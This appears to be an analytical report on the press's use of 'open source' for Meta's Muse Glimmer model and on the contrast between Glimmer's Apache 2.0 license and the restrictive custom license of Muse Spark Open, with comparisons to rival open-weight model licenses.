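Meta released Glimmer's weights without the training data or training code, which is one good reason to be careful with the term "open source." Dent doesn't point this out, but he does specify that Meta released the weights and some documentation for developers.

Engadget had made this point a year earlier, when OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss. As with Glimmer, the models were licensed under Apache 2.0, and their training data was not released. *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* explained that they were not open source because OpenAI was sharing the weights but not the underlying code and data. It quoted Benjamin Lee, a professor of engineering and computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, who said that an open-source model "is more than just the weights". Engadget praised the license's flexibility but still did not call the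 models open source, and the same reasoning would exclude Glimmer.

Engadget did not apply this test consistently, though. The same article cited Mistral NeMo and Mistral Small 3 as examples of open-source models. Mistral released the weights of both under Apache 2.0 but did not release the training data, so by this test they are no more open source than gpt-oss. If Dent had this distinction in mind, "open-weight" would have been the natural term, since Engadget had already used it in the gpt-oss headline. The earlier article is a precedent, but it doesn't prove that the site had a rule.

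Engadget wasn't alone in its caution about gpt-oss. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*, put "open" in quotation marks in both the headline and the first sentence. That may have been partly a joke about OpenAI's name. Still, OpenAI had not been through a dispute like the one over Llama, so a reporter could use such quotation marks without that history.

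### The dispute over Llama

Meta called its Llama models open source for years despite objections from the Open Source Initiative, so reporters had reason to distrust the phrase when Meta used it again. The Columbia Journalism Review had already shown doubt in 2024, when it referred to Llama's so-called "open source" license. A PBS explainer also brought the objections to a general audience, although it describes the Llama license as prohibiting commercial reuse, which was true only of the first version.

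Engadget, however, had mostly accepted Meta's wording. In July 2023, Engadget's *Meta and Microsoft release Llama 2, an AI language model* called the model open source without quotation marks, though it also reported that the model came with an acceptable use policy. It described the first LLaMA as open source "but intended strictly for academics and researchers", a restriction the Open Source Definition doesn't allow.

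A year later, Engadget's *Llama 3.1 is Meta's latest salvo in the battle for AI dominance* said that Meta's models "are open source" and that anyone could modify and use them for free without sharing personal data with Meta. This description overlooked the limit on the largest companies and the contact details Meta asked for before an official download.

In April 2025, Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now* did not use the phrase at all.

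So Engadget used "open source" without quotation marks for models whose licenses broke the Open Source Definition, and added the marks for a model whose license meets it. If the marks were a judgment on Meta's licensing, they belonged on the earlier models. The site may have become more careful after 2024, which would fit its silence on Llama 4 and its explanation of gpt-oss, but Dent doesn't mention Llama or the Open Source Initiative, so his text doesn't directly support this explanation. The five articles, written over three years, could also differ just because reporters and editors make different choices.

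### The license and the DeepSeek remark

Dent may also have written the article without giving the license much thought. He had probably seen the license, because Meta names Apache 2.0 in the first sentence of the announcement he quotes, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists it directly below the release date. But the article shows signs of haste. Dent calls the company "Facebook" at one point, misspells Anthropic, and writes that Meta based Glimmer on Muse Spark 1.2, while the model card refers to version 1.0. If he was working quickly for a general audience, he could easily have left out the license's name as a detail.

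Dent's only comment on licensing is about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. He writes that Glimmer is "not unlike" Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, "which can run on local machines and offers more open licensing". It isn't clear what DeepSeek's licensing is more open than. If Dent meant Glimmer's, he had apparently overlooked Apache 2.0 or assumed that Meta was still using terms like Llama's. He may instead have meant that DeepSeek, like Glimmer, has more open licensing than the closed American models. That reading fits "not unlike" better, since the phrase introduces a similarity.

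On the less generous reading, the remark is wrong. DeepSeek (2026) released the weights and code for its V4 models under the MIT license in April 2026. NVIDIA (2026) lists the same license for an updated version of the smaller V4 model, which reached Hugging Face on July 30, eleven days before Glimmer. The Open Source Initiative has approved both MIT and Apache 2.0, which differ only in fairly minor ways.

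| Subject | MIT, for DeepSeek V4 | Apache 2.0, for Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users, regions or purposes | None | None |
| Passing on copies | Keep the copyright notice and license text | Include the license, keep existing notices, state any changes |
| Patents | Not mentioned | Express license, which ends if the user brings a patent suit over the model |
| Names | Not mentioned | No right to Meta's names, except to describe origin |
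| Duration | Not mentioned | Permanent and irrevocable, except the patent license |

The MIT license requires slightly less of people who distribute the model. A company that sells a fine-tuned version of Glimmer has to state that it changed the weights, which it wouldn't have to do with DeepSeek V4.

Apache 2.0 gives users more patent protection than MIT, though neither license is clearly more open. V4 has a new design for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word fragment to earlier ones. If DeepSeek held a patent on that design, a V4 user would have to argue that MIT's permission to deal in the software "without restriction" implies a patent license. That argument might well succeed, but a Glimmer user wouldn't need it because Apache 2.0 grants a patent license in writing.

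DeepSeek is no more forthcoming about its training data. Its V4 documentation describes the pre-training data as public information from the internet and material licensed from other companies, without naming a dataset.

Dent's remark would have been right about Llama, and he may have been repeating a comparison that was correct until the day he wrote. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license in January 2025. Three months later, Meta released Llama 4 under terms that excluded EU developers and the largest companies.

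The claim that DeepSeek can run on local machines is also imprecise. The smaller V4 model, Flash, has 285 billion weights. Compressed to 4 bits each, they would need about 143 GB, roughly seven times as much as the larger of Glimmer's compressed versions. The bigger model, Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and would need about 800 GB. Both models use only a small share of their weights for each word fragment, which makes them faster, but the computer still has to store all of them. Some of DeepSeek's older and smaller models do run on a home computer. Dent seems to have been speaking generally about DeepSeek, so his remark is weak evidence of what he thought of Glimmer's license.

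Even if Dent overlooked Apache 2.0, that would explain only why he saw no reason to remove the quotation marks, not why he used them. Knowing about the license might not have changed his mind. Amanda Brock of OpenUK called it "a true open source licence" but noted that the model isn't fully open source, because Meta released only the weights, as Saini reported. Dent most likely took the phrase from Meta and kept it in quotation marks because he knew, or suspected, that releasing the weights is not enough to make a model open source.

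### How other outlets described Glimmer

SiliconANGLE called Glimmer "open-source" without quotation marks in its headline and first sentence. It had used the same term for Llama 3.1 in its 2024 article *Meta introduces Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open-source AI model*, which also reported a change to Llama's custom license. Its use of the term for Glimmer is therefore not evidence that it had noticed the move to Apache 2.0.

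Fortune has been similarly relaxed about the term. In 2023, it called the Llama 2 launch "open source news" in the same article that drew attention to the 700-million-user clause. Fortune (2026) also ran Nolan's article on Glimmer, which uses both "open-source" and "open-weight", under a second headline containing "open-source". The editors evidently treated the two terms as interchangeable. The next day, another article in Fortune (2026) defined open-source AI as technology whose developers make "key components" accessible for anyone to examine, modify and build on. Whether Glimmer meets that definition depends on whether the training data is a key component, which Fortune did not specify.

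PBS News Hour told viewers that Glimmer was an open-source model, meaning that anyone can download and modify it. That definition would also cover most of Llama if the exceptions were ignored. Axios reported that Meta was "opening the weights" of Glimmer and would do so for Muse Spark 1.2, then called them the largest American open-source models. Ars Technica referred to "open-weight" language models and called Glimmer an "open model", while eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) described a return to an "open-weight strategy".

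The table compares five of the articles on the two facts that matter most to the dispute, the license and the missing training data.

| Outlet | Term for Glimmer | Names Apache 2.0 | Separates weights from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget | "Open source", in quotation marks | No | No |
| Fortune (Nolan) | Open-source; open-weight in the headline | No | No |
| Thurrott | Open source and open weight | Yes, quoting Meta | No |
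| Verdict | Neither; says Meta published the weights | Yes | No |
| Campus Technology | Open-weight | No | Yes |

None of the five articles tells readers both that open-weight differs from open source and that Glimmer's license is more permissive than Llama's. Campus Technology explains the first point most clearly but leaves out the second. Thurrott quotes the license and calls the model both open-weight and open source without explaining the difference. Verdict is accurate, but it follows Meta's announcement so closely that its wording may not reflect a deliberate decision to avoid "open source".

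These ten outlets are a small, non-random sample, and all of them publish in English. Several worked from the same announcement, so their word choices aren't ten independent judgments. Their coverage shows that reporters had no agreed term for a model like Glimmer in August 2026, and that a single newsroom could use two. The sample is too limited to establish how much of the press doubted Meta's use of "open source", or whether such doubts were growing. Only Engadget put the phrase in quotation marks, and the outlets that wrote "open-weight" may have chosen it for precision, or copied it from Meta, without meaning to reject "open source".

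## Why Meta used Apache 2.0 for Glimmer and a custom license for Muse Spark Open

Meta didn't explain in its October announcement of Muse Spark Open why the model has a stricter license than Glimmer. Its executives have spoken about openness in general, but readers have to infer the reasons for the two licenses from what the company released, when, and on what terms.

Meta may have returned to openness because it believes in it, or it may be giving away a small model so that developers will later pay for larger ones. Both explanations fit much of the evidence.

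### Openness as a principle

Mark Zuckerberg's August essay supports the first explanation, because a license that lets even competitors use the model serves his aim of keeping a few companies from controlling AI.

On the day it released Glimmer, Meta also promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. The promise is better evidence than the essay because keeping it could cost Meta money. Meta was selling access to Muse Spark, and once the weights were public, other companies could sell access too.

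Meta's plan predated August. In April, Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions of Muse Spark, though it offered developers the first version only as a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) called that arrangement even more proprietary than rivals' paid models.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in September on the podcast *Sources*. He said it was "quite dangerous" that rivals were training more advanced models and then not releasing them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*. Constantin considers this nearly the opposite of Meta's policy in October, when it kept its own best model closed. The contradiction may be smaller, because Zuckerberg could have meant models that nobody outside the company can use at all, and Meta does not object to selling access to a closed model.

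Even so, a belief in openness would not fully explain what Meta did. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would release "some" open source models, which left room to withhold others. His argument for openness also applies most strongly to the most powerful models, because releasing a model that fits on a home computer does little to stop a few companies from controlling the most capable AI.

### A free model that leads to paid ones

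Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has said that users will tinker at small scale and then scale up. This is the closest Meta has come to describing Glimmer as a way to attract customers.

For example, a developer might use Glimmer on a home computer to build a program that sorts invoices, without paying Meta. If the developer's employer then wants the program to handle harder documents, the program may need a larger model. Meta trained Glimmer to imitate Muse Spark, so instructions written for Glimmer will probably work well with Muse Spark. That would make it easy to switch to Muse Spark, which Meta charges for.

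The timing fits this explanation. Meta opened its paid API to developers on July 9, 2026 with Muse Spark 1.1, and added version 1.2 and a coding tool, Muse Code, on August 5, according to Mixpeek, which sells software for searching video and documents. Meta released Glimmer five days later. The API's product page, *Models*, promotes the paid models for coding and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task in many steps. Meta also designed Glimmer for agentic work.

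But Wang doesn't mention paying in that remark, so the step from free users to paying customers is an inference. Apache 2.0 also doesn't require anyone to stay with Meta. The employer could rent more machines and run more copies of Glimmer, or switch to another company's model.

Meta may also care more about winning users than making quick profits from its API. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that Muse Spark 1.1 cost a fraction of the $25 to $50 per million output tokens that near rivals charged. Zuckerberg said the other laboratories had "very high margins", and according to the article, Meta can subsidize its models with advertising revenue.

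Meta may also want data from Glimmer users. Mixpeek reports that Meta charges far less for Muse Spark 1.3 to customers who let it use their traffic to improve its products. Meta gets no such data from people who run Glimmer on their own computers, but it could gain some when they move to the API.

The best evidence for the commercial explanation is Muse Wonder, a more capable model that Meta launched on October 12 and kept closed. Three days later, Wang said, "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", as Constantin reported. Wang's reasons were "safety and capabilities", which Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, paraphrased as security and performance. "Capabilities" could mean that a model is too dangerous to release or too valuable to give away.

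A company can believe in sharing small models and still want to sell large ones. The two explanations differ most in the license terms they predict for a large model whose weights Meta had promised to open. A company acting only on principle would have little reason to license it more strictly than Glimmer, while one with a product to protect would want to limit how competitors sell the model.

### What Meta released in October

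Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15, just over nine weeks after promising them. The model has 816 billion weights but uses 42 billion of them for each word fragment. According to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2 and trained it further for safety, because people who download a model run it without the protections built into Meta's own services.

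By then, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's newest model. Meta had released version 1.3 on September 2 and, according to Constantin, had not decided that month whether to open it. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers who work on PyTorch, software for building AI models, explains that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as 1.3, so the two differ in the later stages of training.

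Some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged the model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, disagreed and estimated that it had lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index by only one point. So Meta essentially kept its promise to release weights. As reported, that promise did not cover the license.

Very few people can run Muse Spark Open themselves. Meta demonstrated it on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. At full precision the weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, so even that setup requires compressing them to roughly 8 bits each. Most businesses will instead use a hosting company, which runs the model on its own machines and charges per request. Seven hosting companies, including Baseten, Groq and Together AI, offered the model from the first day.

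### The Muse Model License

Meta describes the license as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Riley and Lambert report the main clauses and agree on most of them.

Developers can adapt Muse Spark Open and include it in their own software for free, and companies may use it internally for research and other work. But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes a threshold. Products built on the model must display a label, which Riley gives as "Built with Muse Spark Open" and Lambert as "Built with Muse". Users must also agree to an acceptable use policy and may not use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

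Most of these terms resemble Llama's. The startup that wanted to help run road tunnels could build on Glimmer, but not on Llama 4 or Muse Spark Open. Meta has also returned to gated downloads, according to Mixpeek's listing of Muse Spark Open as gated on Hugging Face.

Lambert adds that the conditions apply to the model's outputs and to derivatives, which makes it unclear whether developers can safely use the model to generate training data. Suppose a laboratory trains a small model on a million math solutions written by Muse Spark Open. The small model might have to carry Meta's label and use policy, and a company that hosted it might need an agreement with Meta, even though it contained none of Meta's weights. If Glimmer had written the solutions, the laboratory could release the small model under any name and license.

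This clause is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay, which argued that developers should be free to train models on other models' outputs. The license doesn't seem to forbid such training, but its conditions would discourage a competitor from doing it.

The license also affects anyone who wants to repeat Glimmer's training with Muse Spark Open as the teacher. The model uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights at a time, so scoring 15 trillion word fragments would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the prices used earlier, that would cost about $2.2 million, compared with $40 million if the model used all its weights at once. A well-funded laboratory could afford $2.2 million, so the license may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

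The license doesn't meet the Open Source Definition, because it forbids particular uses and sets different terms for hosting companies than for other businesses. Meta's announcement calls the model "open-weight" throughout, but its PyTorch team called it "a top open source choice for safety". Lambert, who has criticized such terms for years, wrote that the use policy alone makes the model "extremely not open-source" by the standards of open source software.

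### How the $20 million threshold works

According to Riley, the clause covers companies that charge for hosted access to the model, and it takes effect once their gross revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million. Gross revenue is measured before costs, so a hosting company that took in $21 million and spent all of it on hardware and electricity would still be over the limit.

Suppose a new hosting company earns $1 million in its first month, and its monthly revenue grows by $200,000 every month after that. It will have taken in $19 million after ten months and $22 million after eleven. It could host Muse Spark Open for the first ten months without asking Meta, but would need an agreement in the eleventh.

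Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million per month, which is twelve times as high. At that threshold, the same company would not need an agreement until its ninth year. Lambert also describes the clause as applying to companies that deploy the model, without limiting it to those that sell hosting. Meta probably plans something closer to Riley's description. Lambert may have had other licenses in mind, since Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, and the French company Mistral have both used a threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue.

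Lambert says the clause counts revenue from a company's entire business, and Riley's wording suggests the same. If so, a telephone company with billions in revenue would need Meta's agreement before selling any access to the model, while a small specialist could start selling immediately.

What counts as a "hosted service" is less clear. A company that sells direct access to the model clearly offers one. A company that sells accounting software that includes the model probably does not, because developers may, according to Riley, ship the model in their own software for free. A general chatbot that does little more than pass questions to the model would be harder to classify.

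The threshold differs from the 700-million-user clause in Llama's licenses in nearly every respect.

| Question | Llama 4 | Muse Spark Open, as Riley reports it |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted? | Monthly users of all the company's products | Gross revenue over 12 months |
| Limit | 700 million | $20 million |
| Which companies does it affect? | Any company over the limit, whatever it does with the model | Only those that sell the model as a hosted service |
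| When does the count take place? | Once, for the month before release | Whenever revenue passes the limit |
| Can a company grow into it? | No | Yes |

A messaging company with 800 million users would have needed Meta's permission even to test Llama 4 internally. It could use Muse Spark Open internally without permission, and probably in its app too, since neither Riley nor Lambert reports a limit on the number of users. A hosting company with 2,000 customers and $25 million in revenue could offer Llama 4 without asking Meta, but would need permission to offer Muse Spark Open.

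Meta seems to have changed its mind about which companies it most needs to restrict. The Llama clause kept the model from a few very large companies that compete with Facebook and Instagram. The new clause affects far smaller companies that compete directly with Meta's API by selling the same model. Meta had no comparable business to protect when it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Lambert writes that other prominent developers of open models use revenue thresholds to get a share of what hosting companies earn. Meta probably has the same aim, but its announcement doesn't mention revenue sharing, and Meta could also use the agreements to set prices or refuse some hosts.

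### Whether safety explains the difference

Meta has given safety as a reason for keeping its best models closed, and safety might also explain part of Muse Spark Open's custom license. The model is much more capable than Glimmer, so people could do more harm with it. Meta says that open weights carry "their own considerations", that it gave the model additional safety training for that reason, and that the model met the thresholds in the company's safety framework.

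This could justify forbidding some uses of only the larger model, but it justifies the specific bans less well. Managing a water supply is useful, and a more capable model might do it more safely than Glimmer, whose license allows it. Meta has also made exceptions to such bans, as in November 2024, when it opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors despite the policy's ban on military use.

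The hosting clause may also have a safety purpose. Unlike Meta, a hosting company can see the requests people send to the model, and Meta could require it to watch for misuse as part of an agreement. But exempting small hosts would make little sense for that purpose, because they probably have the fewest staff to monitor requests. A revenue threshold makes more sense if the purpose is to collect money from companies that can afford to pay.

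Constantin suggests a different reason, which is that Meta's split between open and closed models matches the one behind the EU's open-source exemption. That may explain Glimmer's license, but probably not Muse Spark Open's. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a license doesn't qualify if it requires companies above a certain number of users to get separate permission, and Muse Spark Open's revenue threshold has much the same effect. If Meta had wanted the exemption for the larger model, Apache 2.0 would have been the obvious choice.

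### How rivals license their models

Meta might also have chosen the two licenses to match its competitors, if they gave away small models without conditions but restricted large ones. The table lists some well-known models from other companies, with the total number of weights in billions.

| Model | Release | Weights (billions) | License | Commercial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 21 | Apache 2.0 | None |
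| Mistral Devstral Small 2 | December 2025 | 24 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Alibaba Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 27 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Google Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 | Qwen License | Separate license above 100 million monthly users |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Mistral Devstral 2 | December 2025 | 123 | Modified MIT | No rights for companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue |
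| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Zhipu GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 | MIT | None |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | Modified MIT | "Kimi K2" label above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | MIT | None |

The four models close to Glimmer's size also use Apache 2.0, though this was a recent development. Google released earlier Gemma models under its own terms and changed to Apache 2.0 only four months before Glimmer came out. In 2024, Mistral released Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter coding model, under its Non-Production License. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that surveyed model licenses, that license requires companies to get a separate agreement for commercial use, regardless of how many users or how much revenue they have.

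By August 2026, a custom license would have put Glimmer at a disadvantage. A developer who disliked Meta's terms could have downloaded Gemma 4 or Qwen3.6 instead and built much the same product. Meta also had little to lose by giving up control over hosting, since a model this small is meant for people to run themselves.

The large models' licenses are more mixed. Four of the seven have no commercial limit, including the license for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about twice the size of Muse Spark Open. Kimi K2's modified license requires only that the most successful companies display a label. Commercial limits are common among the large models in this small, selective list, but they are not the norm. Kimi, GLM and Mistral Large have newer versions, which may have different terms, as Meta changed Llama's terms between versions.

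Mistral's two Devstral models are the best evidence that size affects the choice of license. Mistral released them on the same day for the same kind of programming work, but put the small one under Apache 2.0 and barred larger companies from using the big one without a separate deal. According to IntuitionLabs, several developers pair a permissive model with a restricted one in this way, in the same family and on the same date. Meta's two licenses follow this pattern, except that they came nine weeks apart.

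Other developers also restrict companies based on how many users they have, as Meta did with Llama. Tencent's license for its Hunyuan models sets the threshold at 100 million monthly users, and IntuitionLabs reports that only the number on the release date counts. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, wrote its own license for a model it released in February 2026. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Model License M2.5* classifies that license as "Proprietary Free", meaning that the model costs nothing but the license isn't open source.

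Meta's hosting clause covers fewer uses than Mistral's limit for Devstral 2, but it applies at a lower revenue. A manufacturer with $500 million in annual revenue could use Muse Spark Open in its own offices, but could not use Devstral 2 at all under its standard license. A hosting company with $30 million in annual revenue would need Meta's agreement to offer Muse Spark Open, but could offer Devstral 2 freely because its monthly revenue of $2.5 million is below Mistral's limit.

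Since several rivals release large models without such limits, Meta must have expected enough demand for Muse Spark Open to attach conditions. Businesses that wanted a powerful American model they could download had few alternatives. In Meta's published benchmark results, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agentic work, while the American open-weight models Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 31.1 and 27.2, as Riley reported.

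Businesses willing to use Chinese models had better options than Muse Spark Open. Kimi K3 scored 85 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 76.4 for Muse Spark Open. Lambert judged Muse Spark Open good enough to be widely useful but behind both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Saini summarized the purpose of the Glimmer release as winning developers back from Chinese rivals. If that is Meta's main goal, the custom license works against it. Wang has said that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American, and Apache 2.0 would have served that aim better.

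Lambert expects many developers to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He writes that almost nobody complied with the labeling rules for Llama and Kimi. He also finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, so users may tolerate some inconvenient terms from Meta. But he considers a complicated license an unnecessary risk for a company that is trying to regain users.

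Meta took that risk with the larger model, which other companies could profitably host, but not with the one people can run at home. This choice fits the commercial explanation better than a commitment to openness, although principle may partly explain why Meta published the larger model's weights at all.
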